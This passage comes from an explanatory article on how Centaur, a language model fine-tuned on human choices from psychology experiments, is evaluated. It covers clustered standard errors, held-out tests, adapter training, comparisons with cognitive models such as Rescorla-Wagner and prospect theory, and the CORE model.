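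With this many observations, almost any difference is statistically significant. The difference of 0.14 was 0.20 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.7 and the standard error about 0.001. In a test like this one, a difference of 0.002 would be significant, although it would change the typical probability that a model gives to a person's choice only from 0.644 to 0.643.

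The number in brackets is twice the number of choices, minus two, so the test treated every choice as independent and the two models' scores as separate samples. Both assumptions are wrong. Someone who presses the same key a hundred times produces a hundred scores, but far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence about how well a model predicts people, so treating the choices as independent makes the standard error too small. Treating the scores as separate samples has the opposite effect, because both models predicted the same choices and some choices are hard for any model. Comparing the models choice by choice removes this shared difficulty and makes the standard error smaller.

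Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic about testing language models, gives formulas that correct both. For the second, the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each choice and analyses only the differences. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimate. For the first, the researcher groups the choices into clusters, here one per participant, and computes

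SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of choices, s a score (or a difference between two models' scores) and s̄ the average. The sum covers every pair of different choices by the same participant. If one person's scores tend to be all above or all below average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Miller applied this to a reading test with several questions about each passage and got a standard error about three times as large as the ordinary one.

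For psychology experiments the correction could be larger, since each person makes many more choices. A rule of thumb for its size is the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of observations per cluster (here, a person) and ρ is how strongly they correlate within it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Psych-101 has about 6,000 held-out participants, with roughly 165 choices each. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 17.4 and the standard error would grow by a factor of its square root, about 4.2. Centaur's t of 144 would fall to about 35, which is still overwhelming evidence that Centaur predicts these participants better than Llama does. But the smallest significant difference would rise to about 0.008, which matters when two models are nearly tied.

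Instead of a formula, a researcher can use a cluster bootstrap, which is available in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models. The program draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all of each person's choices, and recomputes the difference between the models. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is.

Clustering standard errors by participant supports claims about new people doing the same experiments. Claims about new experiments require clustering by experiment, which leaves far fewer clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. CORE's 62 studies are just above that minimum, but Oh and Gobet tested their models on only 18 held-out experiments.

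None of these methods accounts for differences between training runs. Binz and Schulz trained CORE only once, so their results don't show how much its score would change with a different random seed.

A statistically significant difference can still be small, so Binz and colleagues report an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Centaur's advantage over Llama has a d of 0.20, which psychologists conventionally call small. The Psych-201 paper computes d for each experiment and then averages the results, so that every experiment counts equally and those with high NLLs don't dominate.

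A small d can add up to strong evidence over a whole session. An advantage of 0.14 per choice means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability about 15% higher than Llama did. Over 100 choices these ratios multiply, so Centaur gives the complete session a probability about 1.2 million times higher. The 15% figure is a modest improvement for predicting a single choice, but the session figure is more relevant when judging which of two models better describes how a particular person behaved.

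## Held-out participants, cover stories and tasks

A low NLL means little when it is computed on choices from the model's training data. A model with enough parameters can memorize individual choices, including mistakes, and still predict a new participant's choices poorly. Researchers therefore hold out some data from training and test only on those data. How much a good score shows depends on how different the held-out data are from the training data. The table lists the usual options, starting with the most similar.

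| Held-out data | What a good score rules out | What the model may still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Later trials by the same people | Memory of the individual training choices | Those people's habits |
| New people in the same experiment | Familiarity with the person | How often people give each answer in that experiment |
| The same task with a new cover story | Familiar words, such as "spaceship" | How people behave in a task with that structure |
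| A changed task, such as one with an extra option | Knowledge of one exact structure | Similar tasks in the training data |
| A new domain | Similar tasks in the training data | Pretraining text and the general format of transcripts |

Suppose a participant plays 200 rounds of a two-armed bandit, and a researcher fits a model to the first 150 and tests it on the last 50. The model can do well by learning that this person favours the left-hand machine, but that won't help it predict anyone else's choices.

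A model tested on new people starts with no information about their individual habits. In one-step prediction, the transcript still includes each person's earlier choices, so a language model can adapt its predictions to that person's habits during the session, even though the researcher hasn't fitted any of its parameters to that person.

However, new participants often answer the same questions as earlier ones, so a table of how often earlier participants gave each answer to each question could predict their answers quite well. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with such a table on one Psych-101 experiment, a grammar-judgement task, fitting one number for each response on each trial. On new participants, the table had an NLL of 1.413, slightly better than Centaur's 1.436. But the table doesn't model the grammar, and it couldn't predict answers to a different set of questions.

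For a language model, "held out" refers only to the fine-tuning, since its pretraining text may already describe the experiment.

### The 2023 study

*Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), an earlier study by two of Centaur's developers, used two very different kinds of held-out data. Binz and Schulz started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's models, and left it unchanged. They gave it each decision as text, took the list of numbers that its last layer computed, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here turns a weighted sum of those numbers into the probability of each choice. They called the result CENTaUR, a name they later reused, with different capitals, for the larger project.

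They trained it on choices13k, a dataset of choices between lotteries with stated odds, and on 67,200 choices by 60 people in the horizon task. In their main tests, they held out choices rather than people. They split the data a hundred times, each time using 90% to fit the weights, 9% to choose how strongly to penalize large weights, and 1% for testing.

On the horizon task, the fine-tuned model had a total NLL of 25,968.6, or 0.386 per choice. The cognitive model scored 0.432 per choice, and LLaMA without fine-tuning scored 0.688, barely better than chance (0.693). Binz and Schulz then adjusted the parameters of both fitted models for each participant. The scores improved to 0.356 for the fine-tuned model and 0.360 for the cognitive model, shrinking the gap from 0.046 to less than 0.004. They could make these adjustments only because the same people appeared in the training and test data.

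The researchers also tested the model on a task it had not been trained on. Participants first learned what some slot machines paid by playing them. They then chose between one of these machines and a new one whose odds were written out, such as a 70% chance of winning a dollar and a 30% chance of losing one. The original study found that people rely too much on the written odds and too little on their own experience.

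Binz and Schulz report the following totals. At 0.693 per choice, the guessing total implies 8,624 choices, from which the last column follows.

| Model | Total NLL | NLL per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the two other tasks | 4,521.1 | 0.524 |
| Guessing | 5,977.7 | 0.693 |
| Unadapted LLaMA | 6,307.9 | 0.731 |

LLaMA did worse than guessing until it was fine-tuned on human choices from other tasks. The fine-tuned model also reproduced the original study's main finding that people rely mostly on the written odds, while LLaMA without fine-tuning gave both kinds of information equal weight.

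One reason to read this result cautiously is that Binz and Schulz used some of the new task's data to choose two settings. One limits the size of the weights, and the other, the temperature, can make all the predictions less extreme. They fitted the weights entirely on other tasks, but the temperature can greatly improve the NLL of a model that picks the right option too confidently. It can't change which option the model favours, so the reliance on written odds doesn't depend on it.

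Second, the held-out task was new mainly in how it combined familiar kinds of options. One training dataset has choices between options that people read about, the other has choices between options that people have tried, and the held-out task pairs one of each. A model can learn how people treat each kind separately, but it would still have to work out which kind people favor when offered one of each, which is what the original study was about.

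Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which includes this task, so only the participants could be new to the model. Centaur scored 0.454 on those participants.

### Training Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur using low-rank adapters, which can change what a model computes in every layer without altering its original parameters. This goes further than fitting a regression to the last layer.

A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers, X, by a large grid of learned numbers, W, to produce a new list, Y. An adapter adds a second route from X to Y:

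Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training keeps W fixed and adjusts only the two thin grids L₁ and L₂. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers. With Centaur's rank of 8, L₁ has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,000 columns. Together they contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many as W. The adapter's contribution must pass through a list of eight numbers in the middle, which limits how it can change the layer.

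The adapters add 0.15% to the model's parameters, which is about 105 million numbers, or roughly ten for every choice in Psych-101. That leaves plenty of room to memorise training data. Binz and colleagues also compressed the fixed parameters to four bits each, which let them train the 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor in about five days.

The training signal came only from human responses. To test whether the benefit came from the human data rather than from fine-tuning in general, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, reasoning and general use. None of the three predicted people's choices better than the original Llama.

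For each experiment, Centaur's developers used 90% of the participants for training and 10% for testing. They made one pass over the training data because longer training led to overfitting, meaning that the model kept improving on its training data but got worse on other data. However, Oh and Gobet point out that the training script published with Centaur specifies five passes, and suggest that the developers picked an early version from a longer run.

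A researcher can detect overfitting only with data outside the training set. The preprint describes a training group and a test group, but no third group for decisions such as when to stop training. If Binz and colleagues made that decision by looking at the test participants, Centaur's score on them is slightly too good. But a single decision of this kind, checked against almost a million choices, could hardly explain an advantage of 0.14 over Llama.

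### Centaur's scores

The preprint reports these average NLLs for one-step prediction. For the new tasks, Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model to the most similar experiment in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the Psych-101 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
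| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models and 0.56 for Llama. Psychologists had designed the cognitive models for these experiments, and Binz and colleagues had fitted them to other people's choices in the same experiments. Llama did almost as well without any training on the experiments, though it could read the instructions and each participant's earlier choices.

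Fine-tuning improved the fit in every experiment. Binz and colleagues also state that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one, but their full table shows two exceptions. The lookup table fit better than Centaur in the grammar task, and the cognitive model fit better in the horizon task (0.360 against Centaur's 0.403).

### How new the tasks were

The magic-carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task in which participants choose magic carpets instead of flying spaceships to planets. Psych-101 contains two-step experiments with spaceships but none with carpets. Both versions have the same structure, so the experiment only tests whether Centaur depends on the wording of the cover story.

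Changing the cover story from spaceships to carpets apparently made little difference to Centaur's predictions. On new participants in the spaceship experiments, Centaur scored 0.500, Llama 0.608 and the cognitive model 0.604. With carpets, all three scores were within about 0.02 of these. The wording couldn't affect the cognitive model, because its equations contain no story. Centaur's score was similarly stable, which shows that it had learned something about how people behave in this task that doesn't depend on spaceships or aliens.

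The three-armed bandit, known as Maggie's farm, extends the horizon task with a third option. Psych-101 has no three-armed bandits, but it has many with two arms and, according to a footnote in the preprint, some with more than three. Centaur therefore had to predict choices among three options after training on tasks with fewer and more. This is still a better test than a new cover story, since a rule such as "people try the machine they know less about" has to work with three machines instead of two.

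The cognitive model scored 0.98 in this test, much worse than Centaur's 0.42 and not far below the 1.099 of guessing evenly among three options. The same type of model had beaten Centaur on the horizon task, but its parameters came from that task and evidently didn't suit the new one. A psychologist studying Maggie's farm would normally fit the model to data from Maggie's farm, so the gap of 0.56 mostly measures how badly the old parameters transferred, and is only weak evidence about whether the equations describe people in the new task.

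Binz and colleagues tested logical reasoning with questions based on the Law School Admission Test. They deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101, which does include probabilistic and causal reasoning. Centaur improved on Llama by 0.27 on this task, the furthest of the three from the fine-tuning data.

Its score of 1.65 is hard to interpret, though, because the preprint gives no chance level. Each question on the real test has five possible answers, and guessing evenly among them would score 1.609, slightly better than Centaur. But the transcripts may also include responses that are harder to predict, such as people's estimates of their own scores, which would make the chance score higher (worse). We therefore can't tell whether Centaur predicted people's answers better than guessing. Some of its improvement on Llama may also come from learning general things during fine-tuning,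 such as which kinds of answer appear between the brackets and how cautious to be in predicting them.

Binz and colleagues report similar results for six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people well in all of them, while Llama and a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur did so less consistently.

They also mapped all the experiments to show that their test experiments really were different. They used another language model to turn the text before the first human choice into a list of numbers, then reduced these lists to two dimensions. Most of the test experiments landed near the edge of the map. However, the map measures how similar the instructions are as text, and two experiments with very different wording can call for the same behaviour, as the spaceship and carpet stories show.

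*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which looks for psychological theories in data that Centaur simulated, makes a more modest claim about how far its task is from Centaur's training data. Participants chose between options with several numerical attributes, and Centaur had trained on a version in which each attribute was either present or absent. The paper places the new version "near, though not within" the training data. It adds that Centaur may have generalized to this version easily because participants got no feedback and each trial was independent of the others. A new task in which people learn from feedback over many trials would probably be harder, even if its instructions looked just as familiar.

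### Results on larger sets of new tasks

Three held-out tasks are too few to support a claim about new experiments in general. In a larger test, reported in the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its base model on Psych-201 tasks that were not in Centaur's training set. Centaur's predictions were better by an average Cohen's d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The average of 0.28 isn't comparable with the d of 0.20 on Psych-101, which was calculated by pooling all choices instead of averaging over experiments.

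Many of the new tasks closely resemble tasks in the training data. Of the roughly 110 studies that Psych-201 adds, about half are on reinforcement learning or risky choice, and at least five use the two-step task. It also includes the magic-carpet experiment and a study of logical reasoning, so this result partly repeats the earlier tests. The result is good evidence that Centaur's fine-tuning helps with the kinds of experiment common in research on learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues would have to report the gain separately for each domain, or for tasks grouped by their similarity to the training data, to show how far the benefit extends.

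Oh and Gobet compared their fine-tuned models on new participants and new experiments, focusing on eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in Psych-101, all eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, about the same as their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 experiments from Psych-201, they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. So models that score similarly on new participants can score very differently on new tasks.

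The best model they tested without fine-tuning was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. All fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat it on new participants, but only three beat it on the new experiments. Four of the fourteen have short context windows, which cut off a quarter or more of the trials in Psych-101 and may have hurt their predictions on the new experiments too. Most of the fine-tuned models were also smaller than the Qwen3 model. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Psych-201 finding, where Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the same model before fine-tuning. But it does mean that a researcher may predict a new experiment better with a larger model that hasn't been fine-tuned on psychology data than with a small one fine-tuned on 160 experiments.

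Adding more participants would probably make little difference. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for their largest model, the successive gains on Psych-101 were 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every subset contained all 160 experiments, so these gains came only from having more people per experiment. Nobody has yet measured how much training on more kinds of experiment would improve a model's predictions on new tasks.

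Another way to test generalisation is to keep the person and change the task. Psych-101 can't support this because it doesn't link one person's data across experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recruited 601 people, each of whom did several of twelve tasks. The tasks covered bandits, gambles and other trade-offs, category learning and similar problems, and social decisions. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on Psych-101 and called it Centaur, although it is much smaller than the original Centaur. They then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another.

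For participants it had not trained on, this second model did use the information about the individual. On the trade-off tasks, it scored 0.790 when given the person's own choices from another task, 0.858 when given somebody else's, and 0.889 when given none (lower is better). This suggests that people's behaviour in one task helps predict their behaviour in another.

Asano and colleagues also left whole tasks out of the second round of training. On one of the bandits, the NLL rose from 1.462 for new participants to 1.780 when the task itself was new. Most of this increase probably came from differences between the two sets of test choices, because the NLL of the model trained only on Psych-101 rose from 1.493 to 1.819 on the same tests, and leaving the task out made no difference to its training. A fairer measure is how much lower the NLL was with the second round of training than with Psych-101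 alone. Averaged over the twelve tasks, the difference was about 0.006 in both tests, too small to say much about whether the extra training carries over to new tasks.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101, and found that a cognitive model designed for the test predicted people's choices better. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and use feedback to work out which rule applies and when it has changed. On Maggie's farm, by contrast, Centaur had easily outperformed a cognitive model with parameters from another task. How well a language model seems to handle a new task therefore depends partly on how closely the cognitive model it is compared with is tailored to that task.

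## Comparison with cognitive models

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, which together cover most of the experiments in Psych-101. Centaur beat nearly all of them. How much that means depends on what these models compute, how Binz and colleagues fitted them, and what information about the person each model could use in its predictions. The Rescorla-Wagner model, the usual choice for bandit tasks, and the generalized context model, the usual choice for category learning, are simple enough to work through by hand.

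### Learning which option pays

The Rescorla-Wagner model began as a theory of conditioning, the learning of associations between events. In a bandit task, it is the learning model described earlier for reversal learning, which moves its estimate V of the chosen option part of the way towards each payout r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. A formula called softmax then turns the estimates into choice probabilities:

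P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ)

The parameter β is the inverse temperature. If it is 0, every option gets the same probability. If it is large, nearly all the probability goes to the option with the highest estimate.

The table applies this to the three-trial session, with a learning rate of 0.5, an inverse temperature of 2.5 and starting values of 0.5. Namazova and colleagues used the same settings to generate artificial participants for a reversal-learning test.

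| Trial | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Person's choice | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | A | 0.651 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | B | 0.577 | 0.549 |
| Average | | | | | 0.557 |

The average of 0.557 is better than chance (0.693), mainly because the model raised its probability for A after the win. The score also depends on the starting values, which *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* sets to 0. With that change, A's estimate on the third trial is 0.25 and B's is still 0, so the model favours A. The person chooses B, and the session's score worsens to 0.666.

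On bandit tasks, Centaur was compared with a larger version of the plain equations that has six parameters. Two are learning rates, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for those that are worse. Three are weights on an option's estimated value, on whether the person chose it on the previous trial, and on how often they have chosen it so far. The sixth is the starting value. If the weight on how often an option has been chosen is negative, the model leans towards the option the person knows less about, so it can describe the curiosity that the plain equations leave out. Binz and colleagues credit this version to a study of the horizon task, the only bandit task on which it beat Centaur.

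### Sorting objects by similarity

The generalized context model assumes that people remember every example they have seen, along with its category, and judge a new object by its similarity to those examples. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance d:

similarity = exp(−c × d)

The parameter c is the sensitivity. The probability of category A is the total similarity to A's examples divided by the total similarity to all examples.

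Suppose the objects differ only in length. Category A has examples of length 1 and 2, category B has one of length 4, and the new object has length 3. With a sensitivity of 1, its similarity to A's examples is exp(−2) + exp(−1) = 0.135 + 0.368 = 0.503, and its similarity to B's example is exp(−1) = 0.368. The probability of A is therefore 0.503 / 0.871 = 0.578. The examples at 2 and 4 are equally close to the new object, so A is more likely only because of its example at 1. With a sensitivity of 3, that example adds very little similarity, and the probability of A drops to 0.512.

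When objects have several features, the full model also gives each feature an attention weight, so it can describe a person who attends only to size. The version that Binz and colleagues used has no attention weights and fixes the sensitivity at 1. Its only free parameter scales the summed similarities before a softmax. If we code size, colour and shape as 0 or 1, a big black square is at distance 1 from a small black square and 1.41 from a big white triangle. This version therefore treats the small square as more similar, even in a task where only size decides the category. It can still come to favour the right answer, because more of the close matches belong to the right category, but it can't describe somebody who has worked out the rule. In the experiment with the big and small shapes, it scored 0.611, Llama scored 0.582 and Centaur scored 0.539.

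### Choosing between gambles

In prospect theory, the subjective value of a gain grows more slowly than its size, losses count for more than equal gains, and people distort probabilities. If subjective value is the number of points raised to the power 0.7, an 80% chance of 4 points is worth 0.8 × 2.64 = 2.11 and a certain 3 points is worth 2.16, so the model assigns a slightly higher value to the certain 3 points, which the participant chose. Softmax then converts the two values into choice probabilities.

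Binz and colleagues fitted a version with eight parameters. On choices13k, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.656, hardly better than chance. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.534, and Centaur scored 0.427.

### Fitting the parameters

Researchers fit a model by searching for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. This method, maximum likelihood estimation, can overfit badly when there is little data. With a learning rate of 1 and an inverse temperature of 20, the Rescorla-Wagner model gives a probability above 0.999 to the person's second and third choices in the bandit session. Its average NLL falls to 0.231, almost all of it from the first trial, where the model gives both options equal probability. But if B then gives 1 point and the person goes back to A, that one choice adds 20 to the total NLL, because the model gives A a probability close to zero.

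Researchers limit this problem in different ways, depending on how they treat differences between people. Fitting one set of parameters to everybody uses all the data, but the fitted learning rate may not describe anyone if some people learn quickly and others slowly. Fitting each person separately captures such differences but leaves few choices for each estimate. The category-learning models in *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems* even have separate parameters for each block of trials.

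Hierarchical fitting is a compromise between fitting each player separately and fitting one set of parameters to everyone. Each player has their own parameters, which are assumed to come from a group-level distribution estimated at the same time. A player whose choices are ambiguous ends up with parameters near the group's average, while a player with a long and consistent record can end up far from it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used this method for people and language models playing strategic games.

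A better fitting method can't make up for equations that don't allow for what a person does. Stocco and colleagues fitted a memory model to a participant in a guessing game who was more likely to repeat a guess after losing than after winning. Fitting the model to the rates of repeating after losses and after wins, instead of to the overall rate, raised the likelihood from 0.007 to 0.028. The fit was still poor because the model tends to repeat winning guesses.

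### Penalties for extra parameters

A model with more parameters will usually fit the same data better, so researchers who don't hold out any data need some way to correct for this. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, N the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. If a person makes 200 choices, the penalty for a model with three parameters is 6 under AIC and 15.9 under BIC. This is equivalent to adding 0.015 or 0.040 to the average NLL, so the model's average NLL must be lower than a coin flip's by more than that to get a better score.

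Held-out likelihood needs no such formula, because parameters that have only fitted noise make the score on new data worse.

For a model like Centaur, the penalties give absurd results. Its fine-tuning adjusted about 105 million parameters on roughly 9.7 million choices. Halving AIC puts it on the same scale as a total NLL, and the penalty alone is then 105 million. Guessing between two options on all those choices would give a total NLL of only 6.7 million. AIC would therefore rank a coin flip above Centaur, even though Centaur predicts new people far better. The formulas assume that k is small compared with the amount of data and that the fitting makes full use of every parameter. Centaur was instead fine-tuned in a single pass through the data with a small learning rate, starting from a model that already predicted choices quite well.

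It isn't clear which parameters to count. Oh and Gobet varied both the size of the base model and the rank of the adapter, which sets how many numbers fine-tuning can adjust. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model with a rank of 64 scored 0.513 on new participants, and their 14-billion-parameter model with a rank of 4 scored 0.516. Matching their reproduction of Centaur required a model with 8 billion parameters at rank 4, but only 0.6 billion at rank 32. A parameter count also leaves out what the model learned in pretraining, which for Llama includes any psychology in its training text.

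### Shared parameters and personal histories

In the main comparison, Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for each cognitive model to all the training participants, then tested the model on the remaining 10% of participants. Namazova and colleagues object that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately and test them on that person's later trials.

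The Rescorla-Wagner model used for comparison updates its estimates from each person's own choices and payouts, which Centaur also receives in the transcript. But the Rescorla-Wagner model uses the same learning rate and other weights for everyone. If someone switches after every miss for fifty trials, a language model can pick up the pattern and predict the next switch, while the Rescorla-Wagner model still predicts what an average person would do.

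Suppose, for example, that half of the participants repeat their previous choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. A model with one repetition rate for everyone does best by setting it to 0.5, which gives an NLL of 0.693 on every trial. After seeing a person repeat once, a model that allows for both types can assign a probability of 0.9 to that person being a repeater and 0.82 to another repeat. Within a few trials, it predicts almost as well as a model given the person's type from the start, which would have an average NLL of 0.325.

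All the models took the same test. None had seen the test participants before, and the cognitive models had been fitted to thousands of other people's choices in the same experiments. This is the right test of how well a model predicts new people's choices, and a model that adapts to people from their first few choices deserves credit for it. It is a weaker test of whether the cognitive models' equations are right. Psychologists who use the Rescorla-Wagner model generally expect learning rates to differ from person to person, so few of them hold the version tested here, in which everyone shares a single rate.

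There is a way to meet both concerns. A hierarchical model can start each new person with the group-level distribution and, after every choice, give more weight to the parameter values that predicted it well. Its next prediction is then

P(next choice | history) = Σ P(next choice | θ, history) × P(θ | history)

where θ is a set of parameter values and the sum runs over all the possible sets. This uses exactly the information that Centaur has. Binz and colleagues report no such version of their rivals, so we have to piece together from smaller comparisons how much it would help.

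Some results suggest that cognitive models would compare much better with language models if they were adjusted to each participant. In the 2023 study by Binz and Schulz, adjusting both models to each participant in the horizon task shrank the language model's advantage from 0.046 to less than 0.004. The Centaur preprint reports a related result for choices13k and for an experiment where people choose between payments at different times. The cognitive models for these two experiments take no account of a person's earlier choices. When Centaur could read those choices, it scored 0.43 in both experiments, and the cognitive models scored 0.66 (lower is better). When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response without the person's other responses, it only matched the cognitive models. The person's history therefore seems to account for nearly all of Centaur's advantage in these experiments.

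In one case in the published paper, the cognitive models did have individual parameters. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, describe the participants' strategies. One description was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy had an AIC of 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

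They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formula did. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of two rules:

value = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

If only the best expert likes one product, and only the second and third like the other, the first product is worth 1 and the second is worth 2 − 1.25σ. A person with σ above 0.8 therefore follows the best expert, and a person with σ below 0.8 follows the majority. This model has two parameters per person, σ and the inverse temperature, and its AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. In the main comparison, a different model with shared parameters had done worse than Centaur on this kind of task, scoring 0.192 against 0.062. Both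 the equations and the fitting changed, so we can't tell which change led to the improvement. Binz and colleagues also designed the final formula after looking at choices by the same participants on whom they scored it. AIC doesn't correct for that, so the result still needs to be tested on new participants.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) refitted a cognitive model of the two-step task and tested it on one tenth of the participants at a time, with parameters fitted to the other nine tenths. The model's average NLL was 0.588, compared with 0.500 for Centaur and 0.604 for the cognitive model Centaur had been compared with, although the participants may not have been the same. This suggests that fitting shared parameters more carefully improves predictions slightly on that task, but still leaves the model well behind Centaur.

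In the card-sorting test, by contrast, the cognitive model beat Centaur even though Namazova and colleagues fitted a single set of four parameter values to all participants. Its equations describe how attention moves between colour, shape and number. After the signal to keep the current rule, attention moves 97% of the way to that rule, and after the signal to switch, it moves 66% of the way to the alternatives. GeCCo, a 2025 method by Rmus and colleagues, uses a language model to write cognitive models as computer code. According to Oh and Gobet, these models did as well as Centaur or better.

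### How strong the rivals were

Centaur's margin over the cognitive models also depends on how good those models were. The preprint's full table includes a cognitive model for 32 kinds of experiment. Llama without any fine-tuning beat the cognitive model in 24 of them, even though the cognitive models had been fitted to other people doing the same experiments. Some of Llama's advantage must come from its ability to use each participant's history, but some of the cognitive models were plainly weak.

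For six of the 32, including the digit-span and go/no-go tasks, the competing model was a table of how often people press each key when a given key is correct. For digit span, the table takes the correct digit into account but treats errors as equally likely at every position in the row. It scored 0.936, against 0.662 for Llama and 0.552 for Centaur. The comparison included none of the theories that psychologists have developed over decades to explain how people forget items in a list.

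In the gardening task, people decide whether to accept or reject an offer. The cognitive model scored 0.911, worse than the 0.693 a coin flip would score. Setting one parameter in the model's equation to 0 turns its predictions into a coin flip, so a search that worked properly should have found parameter values that scored at least that well, unless the test participants behaved very differently from the training participants. The search may have got stuck. Binz and colleagues used the same procedure, 1,000 rounds of gradient-based optimisation, for every model.

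On the three-armed bandit, the Rescorla-Wagner model had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.98, using parameters carried over from the horizon task, while Centaur's was 0.42. Chance is 1.10, so the Rescorla-Wagner model's NLL was only 11% below chance, compared with 62% for Centaur.

Binz and colleagues don't explain why the parameters transferred so badly, but one possible cause is the scale of the rewards, because the weight on estimated value depends on the units. In the earlier example, an inverse temperature of 2.5 suited payouts of 0 and 1. If the same machines paid 0 and 100, a difference of 0.25 between the estimates would become 25, and the model would give nearly all the probability to one machine on every choice. Conversely, if a weight fitted to large payouts is used with small ones, the model gives the options nearly equal probabilities and scores close to chance, as this one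 did. Payouts in the horizon task are in the tens of points. The new dataset has 510,154 choices, which is plenty for refitting the weight.

### CORE

For CORE, Binz and Schulz fitted one model with 452,608 parameters to all 137 experiments instead of writing a separate model for each task.

CORE reads a transcript one phoneme at a time and stores what it reads in a memory, a square grid of numbers called H, which is empty at the start of each session. For every phoneme, it computes four things from the current input x: a key k, under which to store something; a query q, with which to look something up; a learning rate; and a forgetting factor. Writing λ for the learning rate and f for the forgetting factor, to keep them apart from the symbols used earlier, the steps are

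v = x − H diag(f) k

H ← H diag(f) + diag(λ) v kᵀ

y = H q

The first line computes a prediction error, v, by comparing the input with what the memory already holds under that key, after some forgetting. The second line fades the old contents and adds v under the key. The third looks up the query and returns y, which goes to the next stage.

CORE resembles the two cognitive models from the start of this section. If the memory is a single number, the key is 1 and nothing fades, the second line becomes H ← H + λ(x − H), which is the Rescorla-Wagner update. Looking up a query returns the sum of everything stored, weighted by how well each key matches the query, much as the generalized context model adds up remembered examples weighted by their similarity. Unlike those models, CORE learns from data how to compute its keys, queries and learning rates, so no psychological theory underlies those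 computations. Binz and Schulz acknowledge this, and place CORE between classical cognitive models and black boxes.

The full model has six stacked layers of memory, each with four memories working in parallel. A final step turns the last layer's output into a probability for each of the 26 keys. Binz and Schulz fitted all the parameters together on 7,036,442 choices, with a penalty on large values. The fitting took about a day on one graphics processor. CORE has about one parameter for every 16 choices, whereas Centaur's fine-tuning had about ten parameters for every choice.

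They tested CORE on 597,873 choices from sessions left out of training. They compared it with other models, including a Transformer, the type of network behind Llama and most other language models. This Transformer had the same number of layers and the same width as CORE, and they trained it from scratch on the same experiments. They also removed parts of CORE one at a time. The table gives the totals and the averages per choice calculated from them.

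| Model | Total NLL | NLL per choice |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.439 |
| CORE storing raw inputs, not prediction errors | 266,995 | 0.447 |
| CORE without forgetting | 276,055 | 0.462 |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 0.550 |
| CORE with one layer | 361,488 | 0.605 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.651 |

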